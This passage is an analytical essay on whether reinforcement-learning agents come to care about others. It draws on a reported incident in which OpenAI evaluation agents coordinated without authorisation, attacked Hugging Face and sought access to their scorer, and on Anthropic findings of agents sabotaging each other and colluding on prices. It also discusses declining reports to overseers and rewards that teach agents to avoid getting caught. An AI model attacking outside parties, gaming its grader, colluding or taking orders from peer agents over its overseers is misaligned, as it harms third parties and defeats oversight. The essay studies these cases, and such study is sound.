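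The agents offered each other more help at work as training went on, but their cooperation in the games improved unevenly, depending on the incentives and on whether anything enforced an agreement. In a stag hunt, where six of eight players had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed, one agent chose the hare after noting that only four had chosen the stag last time. In another game, some members of a crew had to leave, and probably die, so that the gas supply would last for the rest. The crew drew lots, but the result wasn't binding. At the last stage tested, two runs ended in catastrophe because the agents chosen to go and the group deferred to each other.

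These agents were trained by reinforcement learning on a shared reward and did not become reliably self-sacrificing. The study can't show how much the shared reward increased or decreased their self-sacrifice, because Zarov and colleagues had no matching model trained to work alone.

### Agents that helped others at their own expense

An incident in July 2026 provided evidence from outside a designed game. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations had separate tasks and were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them made contact with one another, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many agents helped others whose success would not raise their own score, and some sacrificed their own runs to do so.

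Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Their report, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. These are four of the categories:

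| Apparent reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

A language model tagged the agents' reasons, and an agent could have several. The investigators did not have time to check the tags closely. The model also judged that the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. On these figures, helping peers was the main motive for at most about 10 per cent.

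However, the tags cover only the decision to join the attack, and information about the scorer was useful to everyone. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents usually shared discoveries freely, with no clear benefit to their own task. Some passed on their work when their run was about to end.

More strikingly, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own run, because the results would be useful to others. One such experiment would produce its result only after the agent had stopped running. In the investigators' paraphrase, the agent reasoned that it would never see the result but that going ahead would be altruistic.

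Many of the agents making these sacrifices believed they had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and some volunteers thought the scorer was bound to fail them anyway. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed after others urged it on, writing in its reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another agent, which had first proposed one kind of experiment and still hoped to pass, prepared to run it but backed out because it decided the risk to its own task was too high for the likely benefit.

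A calculation shows how little concern such a sacrifice requires. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of passing if it carries on, and that giving up its run would raise the chance of passing by δ for each of *n* others. An agent that gives each of them a weight *w* should give up its run when

*w n* δ > *p*.

If there are 300 others and each gains one percentage point, the group gains 3 expected passes. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of passing should make the sacrifice only if *w* is above 0.2. For an agent that puts its own chance at 0.6 per cent, the threshold is just 0.002. A selfish agent whose chance is exactly zero loses nothing by making the sacrifice, so a request might be enough to persuade it.

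### Where the helpfulness may have come from

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the unauthorised collaboration to generalisation from multi-agent training. In some of its training and evaluation samples, OpenAI lets a model delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate. The company also found rare cases in training where agents without tools for this collaborated anyway. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) had predicted that AI companies would train models to coordinate, because working in parallel gives better results in less time. The multi-agent part of the explanation is therefore unsurprising, but OpenAI does not say how it divided the reward among agents that worked together.

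One hypothesis is that OpenAI trained its models with a summed group reward. Suppose five agents each have a 20 per cent chance of solving their task, so the expected number of successes is one. If one agent abandons its own attempt to find information that raises the others' chances to 30 per cent, the expected number rises to 1.2. That agent gains 0.2 under a summed reward but loses 0.2 under individual rewards. This training would favour giving up one's own score whenever the others gain more, and the habit might persist in an evaluation where agents no longer share a score. OpenAI has published nothing confirming that it trained models this way.

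A rival hypothesis is that the agents were following instructions. In training, a helper that works for a coordinating agent may earn reward when the whole job succeeds. It can do well by carrying out its assignment without understanding the overall plan, and it has no separate score to give up. Such an agent might later treat a peer's request as an order. Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have taken messages from peers as instructions, though they did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated over an action it had recognised as unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

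Both hypotheses allow for a shared reward. They differ in what the agents learned from it, which was either to weigh the group's gain or to do as they were asked. Plain self-interest is a third possibility, because an agent that shares its findings may receive useful ones in return. The three lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Help that nobody asked for | A peer's request | A score the agent could still win |
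|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Only if it may bring something back | Agrees if it expects to benefit | Keeps it |
| Summed group reward | Common when others gain a lot | Agrees if the group gains enough | Gives it up if others gain more |
| Instruction-following | Rare | Agrees, especially to a firm order | May give it up when told to |

No single row fits all the cases. Self-interest can explain much of the ordinary sharing, as in the maze task, where individually rewarded agents did as well as a team. It doesn't explain why one agent arranged for others to receive information after its own run had ended. Agents joined the first wave of risky experiments on their own initiative, which fits a group reward better than instruction-following. Later experiments relied on recruiters and sometimes on heavy pressure. One reluctant recruit cited its earlier commitment and the result's value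 to many others, so its reasoning supports both hypotheses.

The agent that backed out to protect its score acted as a self-interested agent would, but a group-minded agent might have done the same if it thought the others would gain little. A better test would hold the benefit to others constant and separately vary whether a peer gives an order or only describes the need, and whether the agent can still pass. The transcripts don't allow this comparison because recruiters chose agents that had little to lose.

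### A comparison with Anthropic's agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups with much more conflict. In one experiment, three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage one another's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or without a settlement. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time.

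Anthropic concludes that coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning individual agents. If so, the helpfulness of OpenAI's agents probably came from something more specific in their training, which favours the two hypotheses about multi-agent training over the explanation that general ability produced it.

The agents' goals also differed, which weakens the comparison. In the programming experiment only one language could win, whereas OpenAI's agents could all use the same information about the scorer. When their goals matched, Anthropic's agents sometimes worked well together. A group of 45 with the shared goal of finding software flaws built tools and developed specialities. In a pricing game, agents instructed to maximise their own profits began to collude almost as soon as they had a private channel. But in groups told to build a computer game together,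 agents based on two older models often made conflicting changes that they then abandoned, and those based on two newer models avoided conflict mainly by keeping to their own files. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give both companies' models the same tasks, with the same degree of conflict between the agents' goals.

### A lasting habit and concern for others

If the group-reward hypothesis is correct, OpenAI's agents helped in July because helping had raised a shared reward in training. Their helpfulness would then have outlasted the reward, but a habit can do the same. The nurse who works only for her pay might straighten a stranger's pillow on her day off out of habit, without caring how the stranger slept. Turner's argument about reward suggests that the agents need not have been aiming at reward when they helped, but it leaves open what they were aiming at.

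If further training on individual scores made the agents stop helping, that would also not settle whether they had learned to care, because the training might have removed a habit or changed what they valued.

Whom the agents helped is more revealing. Hugging Face gained nothing from their cooperation, and the ethical doubts they expressed rarely limited what they did, although OpenAI reports that some agents declined to take part. Zarov and colleagues found a similar but milder narrowness in whom agents helped. In a test where agents could take control away from a human committee, none did. Early in training, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector or the committee, but later this happened in at most 7 per cent of runs. They suggest that reporting declined because training had never rewarded reports to outsiders, but their experiments don't isolate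 the cause. Humans also care about some people more than others, so helping only a narrow group doesn't rule out caring. But if that group is the one that shared a reward, training on that reward is enough to explain whom the agents help.

Even within the circle, it is unclear whether the agents cared about one another as individuals. Recruiters pressed reluctant agents to end their runs because many others would benefit. People who care about each other sometimes ask for such sacrifices, but so would an agent that cared only about the group's total, not who contributed to it. The helpers also offered other agents a better chance of passing a test, which need not make an agent any better off.

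## What a successful study would show about human values

Suppose the food-sharing experiment proposed earlier succeeds, and only the agents trained with the new prosocial reward pass water to a thirsty Partner. This would be good evidence of value generation in a small neural network. But the compact generator hypothesis is about people, and the result supports it only if four more things are true:

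- A genome could specify the drive.
- The drive works without direct access to another's payoffs.
- The concern extends beyond what the reward named, and lasts.
- The pattern of concern resembles the human one, including its partiality, indifference and spite.

The most developed proposal for such a drive comes from Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who studies how to make AI safe if it learns the way brains do.

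### What genes can locate

A term such as *w r*ⱼ takes only one line of code because the simulator already stores the partner's payoff as a named variable. A brain has no such variable, so whether a genome could specify a drive depends less on the length of the drive's formula than on whether genes can locate each of the formula's inputs.

Byrnes divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex and starts out more or less random, and a "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which genes build and which supplies the rewards. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he asks how an insult can hurt. In his example, an acquaintance called Rita says something about politics that implies she thinks the listener is stupid. To understand this, the listener needs concepts of Rita, politics and what people hint at. The cortex learned all of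 these, so genes can't wire a circuit to them in advance, which is Turner's objection. A learning algorithm could make the connection only if it had a signal that showed when it was right, and something has to compute that signal.

Imprinting in goslings suggests how a crude signal could be enough. A gosling follows whatever striking object it sees 13 to 16 hours after hatching, usually its mother but sometimes a boot or a box. Byrnes proposes that an innate visual detector, too crude to tell a goose from a boot, trains a more precise detector during those hours, after which learning stops permanently. Since genes fix where the trained detector sends its output, another innate circuit can use that output to reward the gosling for staying close to its mother.

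Yoshida and Man's decoder works in a similar way, using the Possessor's own energy level as the training signal. However, their simulation also identifies the Partner's expression for the Possessor, whereas an animal first has to recognise another animal as one of its own kind.

### Estimating another's payoffs

Mohamed and colleagues apply the same idea to rewards. During training, each agent receives everyone's observations and actions but only its own reward. It learns a model of its own reward and uses that model to estimate the other agents' rewards. The method applies most directly when the same rule determines every agent's reward.

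The estimate is an average, which can give the wrong value for a social term that weights being ahead differently from being behind. Suppose an agent has 1 point and its partner has an equal chance of having 0 or 2. The agent is ahead by 1 point half the time, so its guilt term should average 0.5. If the agent calculates guilt from the partner's average of 1 point, the term is 0.

This method removes direct access to payoffs, but it still lets an agent see through its partner's eyes, which people can't do. It would also go wrong if the partner had different tastes. Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* (2025) that people make the same mistake when they want others to have what they would like themselves. An agent that gave its partner the wrong present for this reason would be a less effective helper but a better model of a person.

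### Byrnes's circuit for compassion and spite

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes an innate circuit that would produce both compassion and spite. Suppose that a woman called Zoe, who looks stressed, walks into a room where a man is sitting:

1. Innate detectors in his brainstem respond to simple cues such as her face, gait and voice. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, a conspecific being a member of the same species.
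2. The man's attention moves to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from his own bodily feelings.
3. Any feeling now active in his cortex is one that he associates with Zoe, in this case stress.
4. A small predictor responds to that feeling. It has learned from his own experience which patterns in the cortex go with pleasure or displeasure. It does not learn at this moment, so it doesn't discover that Zoe's stress says nothing about the state of his own body.
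5. Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the predictor's output as Zoe's feeling, and issues a reward or a penalty.

Two other signals determine the size and direction of the reward. Byrnes gives no formula, but his description amounts roughly to

reward = *f* × *a* × *p*,

where *p* is how pleased Zoe seems, *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *a* is the jolt of physiological arousal on noticing her, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. The product *f a* takes the place of the other-regarding weight *w*, except that it changes with the person and the moment. If Zoe is unhappy (*p* = −1), some invented values give:

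| Zoe is | *f* | *a* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boss he likes | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| A neighbour he likes | 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Someone he hardly notices | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An enemy | −1 | 0.8 | +0.8 |

The same rule thus produces partiality, indifference and spite.

Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the shift of attention, and calls the circuit speculative. He doesn't know where most of the neurons are, but suggests looking among those that receive signals from the brain's innate face detector. He also cites experiments in which rats freed trapped companions, but only when the free rats felt friendly towards the trapped ones. This fits a friend-or-enemy signal, although he notes that rats may just find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

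### From sympathy to approval and pride

*Social drives 1* divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: wanting them to be happy | Approval: wanting them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: wanting them to suffer | Provocation: wanting to pick a fight |

The same circuit can produce the desire for approval. Eye contact triggers it strongly, and someone who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. Their pleasure or displeasure at that moment is therefore often about that person, who learns to want others to be pleased with them in particular.

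This would also explain why some people are compassionate but care little about status, and others the reverse. Someone who barely reacts to people in the background but reacts strongly to eye contact would get many more approval rewards than sympathy rewards. Byrnes tentatively predicts that people with generally low arousal care more about status relative to compassion, though he hasn't checked.

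The glossary *Reward Function Design* (2025) extends the account to pride. People can get a faint approval reward by imagining how they look to their friends, and Byrnes suspects that many do so thousands of times a day. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans may feel a little proud of wearing a pair even when alone. If Byrnes is right, an innate response to other people's feelings can develop into a private taste in clothes or pride in being honest. The compact generator hypothesis requires gaps this large between what genes supply and what adults value.

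### Rewards from merely thinking of someone

Byrnes uses spiders to explain why sympathy for an absent friend poses a problem. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the knowledge that one is behind the sofa. If only the visible spider triggers a penalty, a learner may at first fear the hidden one too, because the situations are similar. But each time it thinks of the hidden spider and no penalty follows, the fear weakens. Eventually the learner will feel better just by closing its eyes.

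Byrnes's solution is "generalization upstream of the reward signals". A predictor learns which thoughts go with seeing a spider, and its output can itself trigger the penalty. Thinking of the hidden spider then brings a real penalty, so the fear lasts. Similarly, the thought of a friend suffering in another city can switch on the conspecific flag and produce a real sympathy penalty.

The test with the thirsty Partner is limited because learning is frozen. An agent that passes because thirst looks like hunger might stop giving water if it kept training and got no reward for doing so. People never stop learning, so a human-like concern has to persist through further learning. Experimenters could let training continue after the thirsty Partner appears, without adding any outside reward for giving water. An agent with a drive like the one Byrnes describes might keep helping, because its own predictor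 would still turn the Partner's thirst into a penalty.

In such an agent, a lasting concern for absent friends would count as value generation, even though a learned part of the reward system now supports it. One could object that the agent is again only doing what it is rewarded for, but the hypothesis is about what the genome supplies, and the innate part of Byrnes's circuit contains nothing about absent friends.

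### Looking away

People can escape a sympathy penalty without helping, by thinking about something else. *Social drives 1* lists other ways out, such as coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, as not quite a person, or as actually fine. Byrnes thinks people do all of these, and finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests they do so partly because others admire compassion, and partly because anxiety holds their attention. The circuit can also produce sympathy for things that can't suffer, as when someone worries about a teddy bear.

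Agents with a human-like drive should sometimes turn away from a partner in need, especially when helping is hard. This would lower their cooperation score, so the agents with the highest score may not be the best model of people.

The account is hard to test because almost any treatment of another person fits some combination of *f* and *a*, and Byrnes mostly leaves how the brain sets *f* to future work. Envy of a friend's success doesn't fit the formula, and his 2022 post sketches a separate rule for it. A fair test would measure arousal independently, for example from pupil size, and use it to predict how much concern someone will show.

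### Behaviorist rewards

Most rewards in reinforcement learning are what Byrnes calls "behaviorist" in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), meaning that they depend only on externally visible actions and behaviour or on the state of the world. A curiosity reward is not behaviorist, because it depends on what the agent already knows. The sympathy reward Byrnes describes isn't either, because it depends on what a person is thinking about.

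A summed payoff is behaviorist because it depends on facts about the world, such as how many apples the group has eaten, and not on what the agent believes or attends to. Yoshida and Man's original coupling is also behaviorist, since the Partner's energy is part of the simulated world. Their decoder makes the reward partly non-behaviorist, because the reward then depends on a network inside the Possessor. But this network responds only to the expression in front of it, so thinking of the Partner would not change the reward.

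Byrnes's main worry about behaviorist rewards is that a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying. He expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught. This problem hardly arises in Cleanup, where the simulator counts every apple and an agent can't make it appear that a teammate has eaten when it hasn't.

People often make choices that nobody else observes. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being that offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he lets it destroy a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he explains such refusals by a reward that depends on whether a person believes the aliens are happy. A designer could write the aliens' welfare into a team reward, but genes have no access to that welfare.

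### Does compassion arise by default?

If a good learning algorithm produced compassion by itself, there would be no need to search for an innate social drive. Beren Millidge argued for something close to this in a 2023 essay, which Byrnes quotes at length in *Against empathy-by-default*. A brain can't experience the reward of every possible situation, so it learns a model that predicts reward from its internal description of a situation. "I am eating" and "he is eating" have similar descriptions, so the model may also assign value to the other person's meal. On this view, evolution often has to limit empathy, for example towards rivals.

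Byrnes replies that people who like tofu don't keep liking feta just because it looks similar, since one bite teaches them the difference. In the same way, a baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but will soon learn that this brings no reward.

A small model shows how the correction works. Suppose a learner predicts the reward from a meal by adding a number for eating in general to a number for who is eating. All the numbers start at zero, and its own meals are worth 1. Standard error correction then gives:

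| | Eating in general | "Me" | "Someone else" | Predicted value of another's meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After its own meals only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| After many meals by others, worth 0 to it | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

The shared idea of eating remains, but it no longer affects the value of another's meal. Byrnes also accepts that the concepts overlap permanently, and his own circuit depends on that overlap. He denies only that the overlap by itself produces a lasting motive to help.

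One commenter suggested that the right environment might be enough for people to learn to care about others. Young children depend on others, so another person's well-being often predicts their own, much as it does for agents with a team reward. Byrnes answered that people readily drop what they learned in childhood when circumstances change. For example, he wasn't allowed to drive as a child but started as soon as he was old enough. By the same reasoning, people's concern for their parents should fade once they are financially independent, unless something else sustains it.

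The model supports Byrnes only if the learner can tell the two cases apart and nothing blocks the correction. He accepts that evolution may have produced such a block, but that would itself be a dedicated mechanism. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents did not share food, which fits Byrnes's view. This isn't a strong test of Millidge's view, though, because the network received the two agents' energy levels as separate inputs, which made them easy to tell apart.

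### A society of learners

Even with the right drive, a learner may not develop human-like social traits if the only other agent in its world is a scripted Partner. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) argues that human-like intelligence comes from interaction among many learners. A lone agent in a fixed world eventually repeats what works and stops encountering anything new. Other agents keep changing the world by competing for resources, forming alliances, cheating and detecting cheats. Language then lets groups accumulate knowledge over generations and build institutions that change what individuals gain from cooperating.

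Their subject is intelligence and innovation, not compassion. But if social traits develop in the same way, much of what looks like an individual's character may depend on the group. The same innate drives could produce trusting people in one society and suspicious people in another, so researchers would have to vary the population as well as the reward. Reputation, punishment and payment could also produce much human cooperation by aligning incentives, without anyone caring more about anyone else.

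Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues accept that the social brain is partly innate, writing that cooperating animals rely on "pre-wired neuroendocrine networks" to form bonds. In mammals, the hormone oxytocin surges at birth and during nursing, and helps mother and infant become attached. Friendships and pair bonds extend this system through triggers such as touch and eye contact. Byrnes also accepts that culture matters. The two accounts are therefore largely compatible, and the researchers differ mainly in where they look for an explanation.

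To test whether interaction alone can create concern for others, an experiment could train agents with and without an innate social drive, each kind both in pairs and in large, changing populations. Byrnes's account predicts that agents without the drive will become more skilled in the large population but no more compassionate. If interaction alone can create concern, some of the agents without the drive should keep helping even when helping leaves them worse off and brings no later benefit.

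More cooperation might not lead to more concern. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues observe that as kinship within groups of social mammals increases, division of labour grows, while reciprocity, coalitions and brain size decline.

### Three rewards scored

The table shows how three rewards score on the four requirements. A reward gets 1 if its design meets a requirement on paper, ½ if it partly does, and 0 if it doesn't. The middle column is for the version with a trained decoder.

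| Requirement | Team reward | Yoshida and Man's coupling | Byrnes's sympathy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genome could specify it | 0: genes can't locate others' payoffs | ½: the decoder's output has a fixed place, but the simulation identifies the Partner | ½: each input has a proposed source, but the neurons are unknown |
| No direct access to payoffs | 0: it sums them | 1: it infers hunger from an expression | 1: it infers feelings from the observer's own |
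| Concern extends beyond what the reward named | 0: it already names every payoff | 0: it names hunger, and the agents learned to relieve hunger | 1: it should extend to absent friends and to pride |
| Human-like pattern | 0: everyone counts equally, always | 0: the weight is always 0.5 | 1: it predicts partiality, indifference and spite |
| Total | 0 | 1½ | 3½ |

The totals rank the designs without accounting for how strong the evidence for each one is. Yoshida and Man trained agents and measured their behavior, whereas Byrnes's case rests on everyday experience, animal studies and reasoning about how brains learn. The high score for Byrnes's design is a reason to build his circuit into an agent and test it. A successful test would show only that such a drive can produce human-like concern in an artificial learner. To show that the human brain uses it, researchers would still need evidence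 from people, such as data showing the predicted link between arousal and the balance of status and compassion.

### What a failure would refute

If agents with a new prosocial reward never help a thirsty Partner, the experiment refutes the claim that this drive is enough to make this kind of learner help in this environment. It is much weaker evidence against the compact generator hypothesis, because the drive may have been the wrong one, the network too small or the training too uniform. Byrnes himself warns that human drives operate in a human body and culture, and at human speed, so a faithful copy might produce something different in a machine.

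One failure should count only slightly against the hypothesis. Suppose, for illustration, that a small experiment would succeed one time in five if the hypothesis were true and one time in fifty if it were false. A failure would then lower a probability of 50 per cent to 45 per cent. Ten independent failures would lower it to about 12 per cent, but ten studies that all used two agents and one kind of food would not be independent.

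Some results would count more directly against Byrnes. If agents without any social reward came to help others at their own expense, and kept doing so as they learned, compassion would not have to be built in for learners of that kind. If agents with his complete circuit helped a friend in front of them but lost interest in absent friends, that would weaken his explanation of how concern lasts. Either result could be consistent with the compact generator hypothesis. The first would even support it, since those agents would have come to care with fewer innate drives than Byrnes supposes they need.
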